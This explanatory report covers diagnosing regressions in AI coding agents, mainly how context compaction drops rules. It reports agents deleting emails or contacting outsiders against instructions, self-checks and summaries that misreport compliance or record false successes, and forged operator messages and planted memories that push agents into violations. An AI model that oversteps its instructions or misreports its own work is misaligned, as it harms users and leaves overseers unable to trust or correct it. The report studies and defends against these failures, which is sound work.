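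Complaints are more useful when the company can tell which version of the agent caused them. OpenAI added a feedback command that let engineers trace a conversation to the exact hardware that produced it, and the company was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. Suppose 1% of sessions normally lead to a bad report. If 5,000 sessions on one type of server lead to 100 bad reports instead of the expected 50, the excess is about seven standard errors. Changed expectations can't easily explain this gap, because users on that type of server have no reason to expect more than anyone else.

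Developers can also turn a repeated complaint into a test. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Willison (2026) asked how the team knew that a change to the system prompt was an improvement. Cat Wu said the team was not completely confident, but ran a large set of evaluations to avoid making Claude Code worse. The team had started by testing whether Claude finishes a well-defined task, and was adding tests for behaviour that annoys users, such as finishing two parts out of five and asking whether to continue. Vanik's script had counted the same habit, but a test on fixed tasks can also measure it in an older version that still runs.

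### Finding the cause

Once a team has examples of failure, it can *replay* them by sending the same request again with one thing changed. Anthropic's engineers reduced the compiler bug to a short piece of code that gave wrong results on TPUs and correct ones on ordinary processors, which pointed to the compiler or the chips. An intermittent fault requires many replays at each setting. If a request fails 20% of the time on a faulty server and never on a healthy one, ten replays on the faulty server will all succeed about 11% of the time.

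A replay also has to reproduce the conditions that caused the failure. Sending the last message of a bad Claude Code session to a fresh session would have missed the fault that discarded reasoning after a session had been idle. The same problem arose on a larger scale because staff used a different setup from customers. For the rest of the Codex investigation, OpenAI moved all its employees to the customer setup, and Anthropic promised in April 2026 that more of its staff would use the exact public version.

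When a team doesn't know which of many changes to suspect, it can remove them one at a time, as Anthropic did with the lines of its prompt. Anthropic reports that the line about length hurt quality in combination with other prompt changes, so removing it from the full new prompt could reveal the problem, while adding it alone to the old prompt might have shown nothing. If two lines are both instructions to be brief, removing either one may change very little, so a team should also try removing related lines together.

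OpenAI's engineers found over 60 *feature flags*, switches that turn parts of the software on or off, between a user's request and the chip that ran the model. Sixty switches allow 2⁶⁰, or about a billion billion, combinations. Nobody could test them all, so the team removed the flags, which reduced the possible differences between users.

Investigators can also test a new check on old faults. Anthropic gave its automated code reviewer the change that had caused the loss of reasoning. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see the other code the change depended on, while Opus 4.6 did not. This test covered only one known bug. A fair test would also include harmless changes, to measure how often the reviewer raises false alarms. Wu told Willison in July that the team now adds the changes behind each incident to the tests for its code reviewer.

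A *gradual rollout* gives the new version to a small share of users while the rest keep the old one. If the company chooses those users at random, both groups have similar tasks, use the service on the same days and have read the same complaints online, so a difference between them probably comes from the update. Anthropic released changes to small groups first in 2025 and still missed the server faults. If 5,000 sessions normally produce 50 bad reports, a bug that affects 0.25% of sessions would add at most 12 or 13 reports, which is less than two standard errors.

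In April 2026, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and *soak periods* for any change that might make Claude Code less intelligent. During a soak period, only a limited group uses the new version, so that rare conditions, such as a session resumed after an hour, have time to occur before everyone gets it. These measures might not have stopped the routing fault of August 2025. The fault affected a small share of requests for more than three weeks and became serious only when Anthropic changed how it distributed traffic. Testing that change on correctly routed requests would have found no problem.

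## When an agent compares itself with its own remembered past

OpenAI could test old releases of Codex because it had kept them. An agent that works on one task for days often has no such record. Its earlier instructions, decisions and mistakes may survive only in its own summary. If someone asks whether its work has got worse, it has to answer from that summary and whatever files it can read.

### How compaction works

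Harnesses usually compact a conversation when it fills 90–95% of the context window, the most text the model can take in at once. The harness has the model summarize the work so far, discards the conversation and starts a new one from the summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the model no longer receives anything the summary leaves out in that session. In the common design that *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes, each later round folds the newer turns into the previous summary, so a detail remains available only if every round keeps it.

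The model must choose what to keep in a summary before it's clear what later work will require. It tends to keep the goal, the current state and the next steps because the work can't continue without them. It is more likely to drop a rule about how to do the work, the reason for an earlier decision or a record of a failed attempt. tianpan.co's *Compaction Traps* (2026) describes an agent that fails to write a file because it lacks permission. The summary mentions only that the agent has been working on output files, so the agent tries the same thing again.

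Losing a rule can do more harm. In February 2026, a safety researcher at Meta reported that an agent had started deleting her inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with the open model gpt-oss-120b. They told the agent to suggest emails to delete, but not to delete any until instructed. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. Afterwards, when the user said only something like "continue", it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had kept the rule in 25 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 2 of those. It deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the rule.

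### Does the lost rule cause the violation?

Chen (2026) tested this in *Governance Decay* with seven models and nine rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Each model worked through some harmless tasks and then received a request that the rule forbade. A program, not a language model, checked whether the agent's tool call broke the rule. No model broke the rule when it had the full history. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs. When the models were not given the rule, they did what it forbade in 47% of runs, so a compacted agent often behaved as if it had never been given the rule.

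Two further tests suggest that the summary is the cause. When Chen gave the model GLM-5.1 a summary without the rule, it broke the rule 60% of the time, but it never broke it when Chen added the rule back to the same summary. Chen also had models work from each other's summaries. DeepSeek-V4 broke the rules in 93% of runs with its own summaries and 13% with GLM's, while GLM broke them in 7% of runs with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's. An agent that seems unreliable may therefore be following its instructions well but working from a bad summary.

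The size of the effect depends on how short the summary has to be, and Chen deliberately made the summaries very short. As the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived dropped from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Repeated summarization also increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds. Rules specific to one organization were affected most. Models usually refuse to disclose a customer's social security number even without a rule, because their training discourages it, but without a rule they have no reason to avoid emailing a status report.

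### How many rules survive

Estimates of the loss vary widely. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) compacted configuration files from real coding projects. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied long benchmark runs and real sessions between people and Claude Code.

| Experiment | Material compacted | Rules kept |
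|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | At least 100,000 tokens, mostly unrelated to the rule | 17% on average |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Configuration files, cut by half in each round | 53% after one round, 10% after five |
| Salle and colleagues, benchmark | Long programming runs | About 70% after one round, 36% by the tenth |
| Salle and colleagues, real sessions | Coding sessions with Claude Code | 81% after one round |

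The 17% figure is probably too pessimistic for a typical coding session. Wang and colleagues mostly used small open models, and they placed each rule at the very start of a long history, where it was hardest to keep. With a history of only 10,000 tokens, some models kept about 90% of the rules. Results also varied widely for a single model, with GPT-5.4-mini keeping 98% of the rules in one setting and 6.7% in another.

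The fall from 53% to 10% was measured with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Code's compaction prompt. The model had to halve the text at each compaction, despite an instruction to keep every safety rule word for word. A harness that reloads the configuration file after each compaction would avoid this loss. However, the automatic check may have overcounted the rules that survived, because it searched for their key words. Human readers judged that 28% of the rules counted as kept were weaker than the originals, often because a qualifier was missing.

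In the benchmark runs, later summaries contained fewer rules, but part of this trend may come from a change in the mix of models. Only runs with many compactions have a tenth or thirtieth summary, and some models left out far more rules than others. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51.

Salle and colleagues found 269 instructions in 44 real sessions. The summaries lost only 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

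### Why scores may not fall

Compaction often had little effect on the finished work. In the benchmark runs, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the harness compacted their history at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. At the lower limit, the GPT models went through an average of 15 to 28 compactions per run. But the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored only 0.38 at that limit when reproducing research papers, compared with about 0.60 when compaction began at 260,000 tokens or later.

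Salle and colleagues attribute this to the goal being fixed on these tasks and the agent's progress being saved on disk, so the agent can reread its code after losing the conversation. But a rule such as "do not download the original program" was never in the files, so an agent can keep its score while losing the rules it is supposed to follow. The study was small, with two runs each on three papers and two programs, so it could easily have missed a loss of a few points. It also doesn't show that losing the rules led to cheating, because the cheating in these runs began before the first compaction.

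Rules can also lose their effect while they are still in the conversation. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* reports 4,416 trials with 12 models. Compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at the fifth turn to 33% at the sixteenth, while compliance with instructions to do something stayed at 100%. The proposed explanation is that following a positive instruction leaves examples in the conversation that the agent can copy later, while obeying a prohibition leaves none.

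### The circularity

Suppose one user tells an agent to ask before deleting any email, and another user gives no such instruction. If both histories are summarized as "review the inbox and delete promotional mail", the two agents have the same input from then on. *KVMem* (2026) notes that when two histories lead to the same summary, the model can't recover the difference from the summary alone. If both agents are asked whether they are following their instructions, their answers will have the same distribution, even though only one of them is breaking a rule.

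The effect on a self-check can be large. Imagine an agent with ten rules that follows every rule it still has and breaks 40% of those it has lost, which is close to what Chen measured. The agent then checks its work against the rules in its summary:

| | Rules in the summary | Rules broken, on average | Actual compliance | Compliance in the self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before compaction | 10 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
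| After one round | 5 | 2 | 80% | 100% |
| After five rounds | 1 | 3.6 | 64% | 100% |

When memory loss makes an agent's work worse, it also removes the standard for judging that work, so the agent's self-check keeps showing no decline. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) likewise notes that nobody can detect a summary's errors from the compacted context alone.

An agent can sometimes tell that something is missing from its memory. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), Claude read 2,000 facts about drugs, which the researchers then compressed to about a thirty-seventh of their length. When they asked about 20 of the facts, Claude answered 8 correctly, said it no longer had the information for the other 12, and gave no wrong answers. But this required someone to ask about the missing facts, and an agent that has lost a rule about deleting emails has no reason to ask itself about that rule.

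Deleting old text and leaving a visible gap may be safer than replacing the text with a summary. *CliffCompaction* (2026) reports that agents reread files about four or five more times per task when the harness removed old tool outputs, compared with 2.4 more times when it replaced the history with a summary. The removed outputs left visible gaps, which the agents filled from the original files. But agents given summaries may also have reread less because the summaries already contained what they needed.

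Some summaries contain false information. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) documents cases in which Claude Code ran a command that timed out, and the summary recorded its partial output as a confirmed result. Later sessions treated the result as true. If an agent remembers successes that never happened, or has lost its record of early failures, its past work looks better than it was and its present work looks worse by comparison. Lost rules have the opposite effect and make present work look better. An agent's own account can therefore overstate or understate its decline, and the account alone doesn't show which.

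### The agent as its own judge

Giving the agent its complete logs would restore its memory, but its judgement might have changed too. Suppose an agent used to make 20 mistakes per 100 tasks and notice 80% of them, so it reported 16. It now makes 30 mistakes per 100 tasks but notices only 40% of them, so it reports 12 and appears to have improved. When an agent grades itself, any change in the agent is also a change in the grader, so a single outside grader should review both the old and the new work.

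The agent may also leave its own misconduct out of the record. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model already breaking a rule may be less likely to restate that rule in its summary. They did not test this, but if they are right, the summary is least reliable about rule-breaking, which an investigator most needs to know about.

Claude wrote Ben Vanik's report on Claude Code from his data, so the model was judging itself. If Claude had got worse, its analysis might have been worse too. For instance, it could have mistaken hidden thinking for missing thinking wherever it did not rely on signature lengths. Vanik was still in a better position than someone who asks an agent how it has been doing, because the logs did not depend on Claude's memory. Anyone who had them could count the files read per edit with a script.

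### Three proposed measures

Several projects measure drift in working agents, but they track quite different things. *Agent Drift*, for example, combines twelve signals into a single index, including tool choice, answer length and how often people step in. It uses the first 20 interactions as the baseline. The paper reports that drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions and that the success rate eventually fell from 87.3% to 50.6%. These figures come from 847 simulated workflows, so they depend on the simulation's assumptions and are weak evidence of how quickly deployed agents decline.

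The index would also be hard to use on a real agent. A success rate of 87% measured over a 20-interaction baseline has a standard error of about 7.5 points. The index is calculated over windows of 50 interactions, so the first full window after the baseline ends at interaction 70. The median onset of drift is interaction 73, which leaves almost no time to observe a stable agent. Most of the twelve signals measure change, so an improvement could also register as drift. The paper proposes, among other remedies, summarizing the agent's history every 50 turns. This halves the drift in the simulation, but experiments with real models found that agents lose their rules when their history is summarized.

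*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a tool that compares each user request with short descriptions of good and bad working habits. One bad habit is assuming that a deployment succeeded without checking the live site. The tool's score is the request's average similarity to the three closest good habits minus its similarity to the three closest bad ones. On requests from real Claude Code sessions, it ranked a request labelled as drift above one labelled as normal 83% of the time, but the labels came from another language model.

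Compass scores what the user writes, not what the agent does, although Wang presents it as a detector of drift from a persona. Its score would not change if the agent got worse while its users kept sending the same requests. Compass is better understood as a reminder, because it adds a warning to the agent's context when a request resembles a situation in which the agent has gone wrong before. In a trial with six models, the warnings significantly improved resistance to making things up but had no significant overall effect on three other kinds of behaviour.

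In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) test whether a particular memory is causing harm. They save the agent's state just before an action and let it continue twice, once with the original memory and once with any suspected harmful instruction in it rewritten, keeping everything else the same. They then record whether the rewritten memory changes the next action, stops an attack, prevents a violation or lets the agent complete a task it would otherwise fail. They repeat each comparison three times and take the majority result.

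Replaying every memory would be too slow while an agent is working, so a small model is trained to predict the results. In the hardest test, about 4% of memories were harmful. With a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of harmless memories, the small model found 55% of the harmful ones. Among 1,000 memories, it would therefore catch about 23 of the 41 harmful ones and also flag 96 harmless ones. At the same rate of false flags, Claude Opus 5, given a few examples, found 40% of the harmful memories, so it is only modest reassurance when a strong model reads an agent's memory and finds nothing wrong.

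An attacker planted the harmful memories in these tests, so they did not arise through ordinary use. Changing memories one at a time also cannot reveal missing ones, which are the main problem with compaction. Detecting those requires adding the missing information and checking whether the agent behaves differently, as Chen did by restoring the rule to GLM's summary.

### Records the agent cannot rewrite

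The best-tested fix is to store the original instructions outside the agent's summary and add them back after every compaction. When Chen did this, violations fell from 30% to zero, and each compaction added about 47 tokens. The agents also completed 99% of permitted requests, so the restored instructions did not make them refuse too much.

Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and keep a list of rules. The list contained 90–95% of the rules, depending on the type of conversation. With this list, agents answering two-option questions chose the permitted option 93–96% of the time, up from about 54%, which is close to guessing. Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted everything in the agent's memory by type and copied the rules unchanged. After five rounds, 96% of the rules remained.

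Each method depends on recognizing rules, which is hard when a rule is worded as a fact. For example, "The patient is allergic to penicillin" rules out certain prescriptions without using "never" or "must not". With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.4-mini identified only 62% of such statements as rules. When the prompt instead asked whether removing the statement could make an action unsafe, the model identified 90%.

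An agent may also break a rule it still has. In the inbox experiment, repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Chen found that a forged operator message claiming to replace the stored rules could raise violations from zero to 17%.

Stored instructions also give an outside grader something to check. Chen's program could detect emails sent to outside addresses without any information about what the agent remembered. Less precise rules need a person or a model to judge them, and those judgements vary. When Salle and colleagues used a second model as the judge, the measured share of instructions lost in real sessions rose from 19% to 24.5%. One of the judges Chen tried was useless because it labelled every rule as lost.

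A team can measure the effect of one summary by saving a *checkpoint*, a copy of the agent's full history, just before compaction. The harness can then send the same request to two copies of the agent, one with the full history and one with the summary, and compare their next actions. This is essentially Chen's experiment, and a team could run it routinely on a sample of compactions. It should also run the full-history copy twice to see how often the next action differs by chance. The full history still fits in the context window at that point, and if it is 160,000 tokens long, reading it would cost about $0.64 at Claude Opus 5.5's normal input price.

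Someone other than the agent has to use the checkpoint. Salle and colleagues saved the complete history to a file and told the agent where to find it, but no model's score improved, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the research papers dropped from 0.38 to about 0.24. An agent that has lost a rule may not know there is anything to look up. A checkpoint from late in a run is an imperfect baseline because earlier compactions may already have removed something, so the team should keep the first checkpoint too.

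Finally, a team can give the same task to a fresh copy of the agent, with the same model and harness, the original instructions and the current files. If the fresh copy does clearly better over repeated attempts, the long-running agent's accumulated context is probably at fault. If both do badly, the cause may be the files, the model or the harness, and testing a fresh copy on an early version of the files can help show whether the files are the cause. The fresh copy is at some disadvantage in this comparison because it has to rediscover anything useful the long-running agent learned.

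This check has less evidence behind it than stored instructions do. The experiments by Chen, Wang and colleagues, and Salle and colleagues did not include such a copy. *Agent Drift* proposes restarting agents that have drifted, but tests the idea only in its simulation. Restarting also can't repair damage already in the files, which may be why code in *SlopCodeBench* got worse despite a fresh start at every stage.
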